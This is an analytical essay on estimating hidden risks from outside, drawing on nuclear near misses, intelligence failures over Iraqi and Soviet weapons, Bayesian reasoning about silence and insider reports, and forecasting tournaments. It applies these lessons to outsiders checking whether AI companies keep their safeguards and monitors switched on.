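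One of the most disputed incidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In other accounts, Arkhipov calmed him down, but the submarine was never close to firing. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, calls it perhaps the most serious incident of its kind and adds that Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree before using a nuclear weapon.

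The safeguard worked if the three-officer rule would have held whoever was on board, but the outcome was luck if it depended on Arkhipov's temperament. It would help to know what happened on the two other Soviet submarines that surfaced under American pressure with nuclear torpedoes aboard. If neither captain considered using his torpedo, Savitsky's case looks more like an exception.

A forecaster needs to find out what stopped the event and whether it would do so again, as Baum and colleagues also recommend. A planned check that worked as designed is better evidence of safety than one person's improvisation. It also matters how many safeguards were left. When operators explained an alarm at the low level, two more conferences and a leader's judgement still remained, but the Norwegian rocket alarm had already reached the leader. If someone has since fixed the cause, the incident is weaker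 evidence about next year's risk.

Outsiders hear of only some near misses, and they hear of more from open organisations. Baum and colleagues expect their list to be more complete for the United States because it is relatively transparent and historians have studied it closely. A forecaster who only counted known incidents would therefore rate a country as more dangerous for publishing them. The same mistake would make Anthropic look more dangerous, for finding and reporting its six break-ins, than a company that had never searched its logs.

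### Hellman's 1% a year

Hellman puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war, from all causes, at about 1% a year. He means this only to the nearest power of ten, which covers roughly 0.3% to 3%. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, gets there by ruling out the alternatives. At 10% a year, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years of nuclear deterrence. At 0.1%, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war, which he considers too optimistic. He says he has asked about 1,000 people informally over ten years, and the vast majority agreed with both limits. That shows the limits are intuitive, but it adds little evidence that they are right. (The panel forecasts in a later section are a more disciplined way of using people's judgement.)

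The upper limit follows from the record, but the lower one needs more support. Hellman argues that one major crisis in 66 years implies about fifteen in a thousand years, and that at least one of the fifteen would probably end in nuclear war. The second claim depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". At one in three, the chance of surviving fifteen such crises is about 1 in 440. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. At that risk, the chance of surviving all fifteen is 86%.

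Hellman replies that neither man knew about the nuclear torpedoes, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba to repel an invasion. This is a good reason to estimate a higher risk than Bundy did, though it doesn't show how much higher. The disagreement is also a warning about relying on inside information, because Kennedy and Bundy both had access to the American government's secrets and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than thirty.

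Hellman's earlier model, from 2008, covered only crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Baum and colleagues, he multiplied 0.06 triggering events a year by a one-in-three chance that each grows into a major crisis, a 10% to 50% chance that somebody then uses a nuclear weapon, and a 10% to 50% chance that this escalates to full-scale war. The result is a probability of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. He now prefers the simpler argument because he thinks fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

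Hellman's 1% is close to the 0.9% median that Barrett and colleagues obtained, and they mention the similarity as a partial check on their work. The check is weak because they took their crisis rate from Hellman, and because his figure covers every route to nuclear war while theirs covers only mistaken retaliation. If both numbers were exactly right, very little of the risk could come from a deliberate first strike.

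### Fourteen scenarios and no total

Baum and colleagues tried to list every route to nuclear war and found 14. In six, a country knowingly strikes first after a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis escalates, on purpose or by mistake. In four more, a country mistakes a nuclear explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, for an act of war. The last four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a non-military event such as a rocket launch, human error or faulty equipment. The 2013 study dealt mainly with false alarms.

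The yearly rate of nuclear war would be the sum over all 14, but the authors declined to calculate it. They wrote that putting numbers on the steps "would require considerable guesswork and is likely to be quite mistaken". Their caution is understandable, given how much one leader's decision in 1995 affected the earlier model's answer. But people who set missile alert levels or budgets still have to assume something about the risk, and their assumption is harder to criticise without a published figure. A wide range published with its inputs, as in the 2013 paper, seems more useful than no figure.

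Barrett later described two routes to nuclear war that the 2013 model left out. A conventional war near Russia's borders could escalate if, for example, NATO aircraft bombed command posts that Russia also needed for its nuclear forces. Russia may also have a "Dead Hand" system, which would let an officer in a bunker launch missiles if sensors detected a nuclear explosion and contact with the leadership was lost. Western analysts disagree about how much of this system Russia deployed, so even the structure of the fault tree depends on secret information.

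Another weakness is the assumption that alarms arrive at random, independently of one another and of any crisis. Baum and colleagues point out that countries often hold more military exercises when tension is high, and the other side can mistake an exercise for preparations to attack. NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a crisis it would have treated one as a sign of attack. A single fault could then both deprive operators of sensor data and make them suspect an attack. A later section covers such shared causes of failure.

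It is hard to tell whether the 2013 estimate is too high or too low. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are probably too high, including the crisis rate, which comes mostly from the Cold War, but that the routes to war they left out may make the total too low. Scouras, a nuclear risk specialist at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, considers all existing estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war "of questionable validity", because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis.

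Officials with access to secret data may have had no better estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war than the public one. At the request of Congress, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, looked into official estimates. Its first report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), used only unclassified information and concluded that comparing the risks of different options may help decision-makers more than an absolute figure. The committee then held seven months of classified meetings and found few official efforts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war, according to its 2024 report of the same title. The main exception was a tool at Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The tool produces an assessment for each nuclear-armed adversary and updates it daily, but it gives no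 probabilities and leaves out inadvertent and accidental launches. The committee did not claim to have seen everything.

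## Intelligence estimates of hidden weapons in Iraq and the Soviet Union

Spy agencies are outside forecasters too. They have satellites, intercepted messages and paid informants, but the governments they watch try to control what they see. In October 2002 the American agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but after the invasion nobody could find the stockpiles. In the 1980s some respected Western scientists made the opposite mistake by accepting a Soviet story about bad meat that hid a leak from a germ-weapons site. Koblentz (2009) points out that intelligence agencies have a long record of overestimating and underestimating biological weapons, though he thinks American intelligence on the Soviet programme was better than its reputation.

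### The October 2002 estimate

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by all the American intelligence agencies. The agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, "probably" including 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, and mobile plants for producing germs. They admitted that they had little specific information on the chemical stockpile, but still expressed "high confidence" in the chemical and biological judgements, according to the *Case Study* (2005) of the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry with access to the agencies' files.

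The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological stocks at about the same time. The only chemical munitions it recovered dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. It found no mobile plants for making biological weapons, and concluded that two trailers suspected of being such plants had almost certainly made hydrogen.

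Nearly all the evidence for the mobile plants came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed summaries to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him in under two years. The agency never tried to check whether he was telling the truth, because its officers considered themselves only a "conduit". The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources, but the others had supplied one report each. One of them later retracted his. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another a fabricator five months before the estimate but never withdrew his report.

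Analysts had several warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Satellite pictures also showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. The analysts guessed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

The main evidence that Iraq had chemical weapons was satellite pictures of a type of tanker truck that had carried them in the 1980s. Analysts reasoned that the trucks were a sign of chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant the army already had the weapons in the field, and that Iraq must therefore have restarted production. Even if each inference was 80% likely, given the one before, the conclusion was only about 51% likely (0.8³). The WMD Commission criticized the analysts for not carrying the doubt at each step forward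 to the next.

The analysts also believed that truck activity had increased from March 2002, when the United States began photographing the sites more often. Many analysts did not know about the change. If a truck is at a depot one day in ten, pictures from 20 different days will show it about twice and pictures from 100 days will show it about ten times, even if nothing at the depot has changed.

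### Three diagnoses

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the main judgements about Iraq's weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports (Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). The committee blamed "groupthink", which it said had left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons (Los Angeles Times, *What other inquiries found*, 2005).

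The WMD Commission was more sympathetic to the analysts' initial suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had lied to inspectors. The agencies had also underestimated it before the 1991 war, when they thought it might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Iraq later admitted to more than 30,000. The commission objected that a reasonable suspicion "hardened into a presumption", until analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement.

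The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had also studied the failure for the government, agrees in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the analysts made serious errors. But he argues that a careful reading of the same evidence would still have pointed to weapons, though with much less certainty. Foreign agencies with different evidence had reached the same general conclusion, which suggests that Iraq's history influenced the agencies more than any one report did. The truth was also hard to believe. Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he had the weapons while he tried to persuade the United Nations that he did not.

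Jervis also defends the analysts against the Senate committee's complaint that they relied on "analytical judgments", because analysts seldom have direct proof and have to infer. He thinks their main fault was failing to realise, or to tell anyone, how much their conclusion depended on what seemed plausible.

Jervis's case is strong for October 2002 but weaker for the following winter, when United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq and found no such weapons. The agencies did not reassess. Jervis suspects that by then people knew the war was coming and had stopped looking hard at the evidence. He considers the failure to reassess the best evidence that politics affected the intelligence, though he does not think politics explains the original mistake.

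### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. A military biological site, Compound 19, lay just upwind of the affected district. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and its officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

Rumours of an accident reached the West that October through an émigré newspaper. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the CIA at first thought the evidence was insufficient. Its analysts then re-examined satellite pictures and intercepts from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks. By about 1980 they considered the evidence for a leak circumstantial but "compelling".

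The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. He was sceptical because most of the agency's reports from Soviet doctors were second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. His doubts probably grew when another American accusation, that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, proved unsubstantiated. In April 1988 he arranged for Soviet health officials to present autopsy data in three American cities, and he called their explanation "completely plausible". A year later he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

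Meselson's experience with yellow rain may have made him too distrustful of the intelligence agencies, much as the surprise of 1991 later made the agencies too distrustful of Iraq. He also relied on medical evidence that Soviet officials had chosen to show him. An outsider who judges an AI model from test results that its developer selected has the same problem.

The officials' own figures gave reason to doubt the meat story. They reported 79 cases, nearly all adults and two-thirds of them male, with never more than one in a household. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memo to the CIA's deputy director, found this pattern surprising for black-market meat and thought it fitted an accident at work far better. Families usually share meat. If each of the 79 victims had a 3% chance of someone else in the household falling ill from the same meat, the chance of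 no such case would be 0.97⁷⁹, or about 9%. At 10% per victim, it would be about 1 in 4,000. The 3% and 10% are guesses. Anyone at the 1988 meetings could have done this calculation without secret intelligence.

The American agencies were right about the leak, but they also got some details wrong, including its size. A Defense Intelligence Agency pamphlet attached to Einsel's memo suggested that a pressurised system had exploded, but people from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent. The pamphlet also repeated reports of 1,000 or more cases, but the confirmed death toll is far below the early rumours.

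In February 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin privately told President Bush that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had come from an accident at a biological weapons site. He said so publicly that May. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, when the official explanation he received blamed a dog. Meselson then led a team to the city. Autopsy slides showed that victims had breathed in the spores. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site, and that livestock had died further along the same line.

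The new evidence also resolved a puzzle about how long the outbreak lasted. People had kept falling ill for about six weeks, and both sides wrongly assumed that was too long for a single cloud of spores. The Soviet account blamed meat for all the cases, and American analysts blamed it for the later ones. But research from the 1950s, since overlooked, had shown that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms.

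Western governments had suspected the Soviet programme without knowing how large it was. *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), a study of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, blames this on complacency after the 1972 treaty. The Soviet Union had built a huge research organisation, Biopreparat, which it passed off as civilian. According to the National Security Archive, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and began to describe the organisation. Wampler and Blanton conclude that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the problem.

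### How much silence should count

If a search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the change in the odds that a hidden programme exists:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing nothing if the programme exists ÷ chance of seeing nothing if it does not)*

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. Let *d* be the chance that the search finds signs of a real programme if there is one, and *f* the chance that something innocent causes a false alarm. If there is no programme, the chance of finding nothing is 1 − f. If there is a programme, and the two kinds of sign are independent, the chance is (1 − f)(1 − d). The ratio of the second chance to the first is 1 − d, which can never be more than 1.

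A search that finds nothing never, by itself, raises the odds that a programme exists. If the search would always find a programme, *d* is 1 and finding nothing rules the programme out. If concealment is perfect, *d* is 0, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay the same.

CIA analysts seem to have missed this last point. In one memo they wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by United Nations inspectors showed that Iraq's mobile plants were well hidden. To see why this reasoning is tempting, suppose there is a 50% chance of no programme, a 25% chance of a badly hidden one that each search has an 80% chance of finding, and a 25% chance of a perfectly hidden one.

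| | Before searching | After one failed search | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 50% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Badly hidden programme | 25% | 6.25% | 1.3% |
| Perfectly hidden programme | 25% | 31.25% | 32.9% |
| Any programme | 50% | 37.5% | 34.2% |

A failed search raises the chance of a perfectly hidden programme from 25% to about 31%, because it removes most of the chance of a badly hidden one. But it lowers the chance that there is any programme at all. The analysts were right that if the plants existed, they must be well hidden, but they did not allow for the possibility that the plants did not exist. The table also shows that however many searches fail, the chance of a programme never falls below one in three, because no search can find a perfectly hidden one.

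The same arithmetic supports both parts of the verdict on Jervis's argument. An analyst who began at 80% because of Iraq's history, and thought the earlier searches had a 40% chance of finding a weapons programme if one existed, should have dropped to 71%, so weapons would still have been likely in October 2002. If the inspections that winter had a 70% chance of finding such a programme, the estimate should have fallen to 42% by the time of the invasion. These inputs are guesses. American analysts believed that the inspectors had not visited the right places, which was a reason to use a lower *d*, but the estimate should still have fallen.

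The Sverdlovsk professor's report that he noticed nothing was weak evidence against a leak. The deaths were concentrated in one part of a city of more than a million people, so someone living elsewhere could easily have missed them. If he had a 90% chance of noticing nothing even after a leak, his report should have cut the odds of a leak by only a tenth.

Unlike a search that finds nothing, a refusal to answer can be more likely when there is something to hide. Suppose a company omits its hacking tests from a system card one time in ten when the results are good and five times in ten when they are bad. An omission then multiplies the odds of bad results by five. But a refusal barely changes the odds if the organisation refuses every request, and some refusals have unusual causes. Saddam limited inspections partly because he feared they would help the Americans find and kill him.

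### What "probably" means

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate at the CIA, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He was alarmed to find that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, and that his colleagues, who had all agreed to it, had meant anything from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixed numerical meanings for such phrases. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the American agencies' rules for written analysis, now includes a similar scale.

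| Directive 203 (2015 version) | Range | Kent's nearest term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | | |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | | |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

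The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the likelihood that a claim is true from their confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind it, and forbids them to put both in one sentence. Two forecasters might both put a filter's failure rate at 10%, one after 1,000 trials and the other from a guess that deserves as much weight as about ten trials. If the filter then fails its next test, the first forecaster should raise the estimate to 10.1% and the second to about 18%. A reader who sees only "10%" cannot tell how much new evidence is likely to change the estimate.

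In 2002, readers could reasonably take "high confidence" to mean both that Iraq almost certainly had the weapons and that the agencies had excellent evidence. The evidence was in fact poor. Fixed scales would not have corrected the analysts' beliefs, but they might have made the gap between the analysts' certainty and their evidence more obvious. The paper *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* argues more broadly that methods designed to eliminate uncertainty can make estimates less accurate and less clear, and that analysts should aim to assess uncertainty instead.

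Many armed forces and police services also grade each report twice. A letter from A to E rates the source's past reliability, and a number from 1 to 5 rates how believable the information is. F and 6 mean that nobody can judge the source or the information, respectively. An untested source with a believable story would be graded F2. Separate grades matter because people easily mistake a believable story for a reliable source. The 2002 estimate described Curveball as "credible", which apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible. Defense Intelligence Agency officers even thought that analysts' belief in the information validated the source. Jervis points out that this is circular, because the source's supposed reliability then becomes a reason to believe the information.

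### Comparing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. He described the method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and all the important evidence, then takes each piece of evidence in turn and judges how well it fits each explanation. Evidence that fits them all does not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst provisionally prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is often not the one with the most in its favour.

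The table below applies the method to an invented AI company that says a filter blocks dangerous requests to its models. Each percentage is the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation at the top of its column is true. Heuer's basic method does not require these percentages.

| Evidence | Filter always on | Off in some internal runs | Off almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a description of the filter | Fits (99%) | Fits (99%) | Fits (99%) |
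| It refuses to release logs of when the filter was on | Fits (90%) | Fits (90%) | Fits (90%) |
| The public model blocks outsiders' dangerous requests | Fits (95%) | Fits (95%) | Conflicts (10%) |
| A former employee describes a test run without the filter | Conflicts (2%) | Fits (20%) | Fits (20%) |

The company's description and its refusal don't affect the estimate. The middle explanation is the only one with no evidence against it. Suppose the forecaster started with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the pieces of evidence are independent. Multiplying each starting probability by the percentages in its column, then rescaling the results to total 100%, gives 16%, 81% and 3%. The most likely explanation is now that the filter is off in some internal runs.

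The method would have helped analysts assess the aluminium tubes that Iraq bought before the war. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called that a cover story. Iraq would have said this either way, so the statement was nearly useless as evidence. The tubes' dimensions were much more informative, because they exactly matched those of the tubes in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The State Department's analysts concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, and recorded their dissent in the estimate.

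Experiments on the method have been discouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for their existing view, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), intelligence analysts worked on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Those who had just learned the method were better at judging which information was useful than colleagues who had not, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%.

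Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) looked at how fifty analysts actually worked, in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. Those with training in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. The two papers have authors in common, so they are not fully independent, but no strong result on the other side offsets them. The table still seems worth drawing up to find out which evidence matters. To get from there to a probability, a forecaster would do better to multiply out the odds and average several people's answers. (The next section compares the accuracy of analysts and other forecasters.)

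### What one insider's account is worth

Insiders can reveal things that satellites cannot photograph. *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) reports that Pasechnik gave the West its first real view of Biopreparat, and that Ken Alibek, the programme's second-ranking scientist, confirmed his account after defecting to the United States in 1992. But Curveball also claimed to be an insider, and he misled the American government for years.

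The value of an insider's account depends on how much more likely the insider would be to give it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose an outside forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI company has been running its models with a safeguard off. An engineer then says that it has. If she is ten times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the forecaster's estimate should rise to 53%. If a second, equally credible engineer with independent knowledge says the same, it should rise to 92%. If he had only read her account in a newspaper, his statement should barely change the estimate.

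A hundred reports from the same person are also little better evidence than one, because if the person is lying, all hundred may be false. The WMD Commission found that a steady flow of articles in the president's daily briefing had looked like confirmation even when they all came from one source. Curveball influenced the chemical estimate too. One CIA analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological weapons.

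One test of an insider's claim is whether the insider could have known it. Iraq divided up its secret work, so an informant who reported on all four of its missile, nuclear, chemical and biological programmes should have raised suspicion. None of the analysts noticed, because each saw only the reports on their own subject. An AI engineer may similarly know that a monitor was off on her own team but not whether it was off elsewhere in the company.

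Mistakes should count against a source, because an analyst who keeps repairing them won't find out that the source is unreliable. One Iraqi defector claimed that his country had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts dropped that claim as absurd but used what he said about nerve gas. Another informant reported a castor-oil factory that could make sarin, a nerve agent. Castor beans can yield ricin, a different poison, so the analysts assumed he had meant both poisons.

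A source's motives also matter, and they can make a claim more believable. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons programmes until he defected in 1995. He told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons. Defectors usually gain by describing a threat, so analysts should have given this some weight. They used what he revealed about past weapons but paid little attention to his claim that the weapons were gone, and Jervis says he cannot explain why. Yeltsin's admission was also convincing partly because it embarrassed his own country, although he could blame the old regime.

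If no insider has come forward, how reassuring that is depends on how likely each insider was to speak. Suppose that 200 employees know about a serious problem, and that each independently has a 1% chance of speaking publicly within a year. The chance that nobody does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so a quiet year would be fairly reassuring. If fear of losing pay or a career cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of silence rises to 82%, and a quiet year is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, dated from the mid-1970s, but Pasechnik did not defect to the West until 1989. Legal protection for whistleblowers is useful even in years when nobody uses it, because it makes their silence more informative.

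## How well forecasters do without secret information

The failure over Iraq was one case, and it is hard to say how typical it was. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that American intelligence agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. From 2011 to 2015, however, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a contest that scored forecasts for accuracy. The volunteers who entered had no secret information, yet people often say that the best of them beat professional analysts by about 30%. This claim offers only limited encouragement to outsiders trying to estimate the risk from AI, because the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds and the contest asked a very different kind of question.

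### The tournament

IARPA paid five university teams to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts. According to Horowitz, in *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*, it set them about 100 to 150 questions a year. The questions included whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011 and who would become president of Russia in 2012.

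IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, the score is:

*2 × (f − x)²*

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. A forecaster who says 75% scores 0.125 if the event happens and 1.125 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% scores 0.5 either way. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. For someone who believes the probability is *p*, the expected score is 2p(1 − f)² + 2(1 − p)f², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*.

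The Good Judgment Project, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of its volunteers made in the first two years. The volunteers all had degrees and knew more about politics than most people. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probability and some to teams, and both made forecasts more accurate. It also put the top 2% each year into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They stayed accurate the next year, so their results were not just luck. But Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that 2% is only a cut-off, and casts doubt on whether superforecasters are a distinct type of person.

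Much of the project's success came from how it combined the forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's best formula averaged people's odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to good forecasters, and then adjusted the result, typically towards 0% or 100%. The adjustment is needed because each person knows only part of what the group knows, so a plain average tends to be too cautious. For example, if the average is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3. Squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

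The project could work out how far to adjust its forecasts because it soon learned the answers to its questions. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the size of the adjustment matters a great deal, since squaring the odds turns a 1% forecast into about 0.01%.

### Where the 30% came from

The columnist David Ignatius, citing an unnamed participant in the Good Judgment Project, wrote in the Washington Post on 1 November 2013 that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, say they don't know what he had seen, although both work for Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's work. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*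 quotes a more careful version, in which the project beat a prediction market inside the intelligence community "by 25 or 30 percent".

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the analysts' market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts' market scored an average of 0.23 and the project's best formula scored 0.15, which is 34.7% better, since lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

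That formula combined thousands of ordinary volunteers with a few dozen superforecasters. The study did not test superforecasters separately, so it can't show that they beat analysts. The research consultancy Arb made a more damaging criticism in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), concluding that part of the 34.7% came from the formula, which the agencies could have used on their own analysts' forecasts. The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market for its volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

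Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that in the following year a market of only superforecasters did about as well as the formula. This somewhat supports the original claim, but the inference combines results from different years and questions.

Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a paper on government forecasting, suggested other explanations in a comment on Arb's review. The analysts were specialists who might have been forecasting outside their fields, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. Ruhl also cited experiments in which people gave information too much weight because it was secret. No study has separated these effects from the effect of the formula.

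The market's score may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of the agencies' written reports, which are what officials usually read. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, tried to compare the two. The reports mostly used words instead of numbers, so readers had to translate them into probabilities. Those readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, according to Arb, so the apparent accuracy of the reports depended heavily on who read them. David Mandel's 2019 reply to the study is titled *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*.

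Even a tie between the two markets is encouraging for outsiders, because it means people who relied on public information forecast about as well as people who could also read intercepts.

### The questions these results cover

Analysts with secret information can also forecast well. Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. The analysts erred mostly toward caution, so events they considered likely happened even more often than they had predicted. The study had no comparison group of amateurs, so it can't show how much the secret information helped.

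Many of the tournament's questions were about decisions nobody had made yet. An intercepted message can't reveal a decision before a leader makes it, which may be why secret information added so little. Secret information matters much more when the answer already exists and somebody is hiding it, as with Iraq's weapons. Whether an AI company's monitor was running last Tuesday is that kind of question, and checking the log would answer it better than asking a large group of volunteer forecasters.

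The Brier score is also a poor measure of how well people judge rare events. Someone could become a superforecaster while being wrong by a factor of ten about every very unlikely event. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. They score 0.0002 and 0.000002 if it doesn't happen, and 1.96 and 1.996 if it does. Even if 1% is exactly right, the first forecaster's expected advantage is only 0.00016 per question, about one five-hundredth of the gap between the analysts' market and the winning formula.

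### Nuclear escalation, step by step

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held three workshops on how a crisis might turn into a nuclear war, one each about North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included skilled forecasters, nuclear policy specialists and experts on particular countries, according to Carnegie's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Each group considered four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

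The participants estimated the chance of each of five steps, given that the crisis had reached the one before:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary attacks an American state with one.

They could also add shortcuts, such as a jump from the first deaths straight to an attack on an American state. They discussed their reasons but kept their numbers private so that nobody would copy them.

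The participants' answers typically differed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In the most extreme case, a crisis with China, their estimates for the final step, an attack on an American state, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the most worried participant would expect an attack after about 11 seconds, and the least worried after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

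Much of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion. The same applies to AI safeguards. If one forecaster thinks each of three independent safeguards fails one time in ten, and another thinks each fails one time in a hundred, their estimates of the chance that all three fail will differ by a factor of a thousand.

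Carnegie's argument that the spread reflects real disagreement about escalation, not a fault in the method, is only partly convincing. Some participants did not know what a conditional probability was at first, and a few still struggled after practising. People who write down five small numbers may never ask themselves whether they believe the product. Carnegie also says there is probably no meaningful difference between some of the tiniest estimates. But the disagreement was still very large after Carnegie excluded the highest and lowest 15% of answers, and the estimates of forecasters and subject experts did not differ systematically.

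The participants were also too confident about the route to war. On average, they gave a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow the route they thought most likely, out of sixteen possible routes. But for every crisis they disagreed about which route was most likely, naming between five and eight different ones.

Skilled forecasters can disagree almost as much about a single probability. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight people with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Their answers ran from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a range of about seven orders of magnitude.

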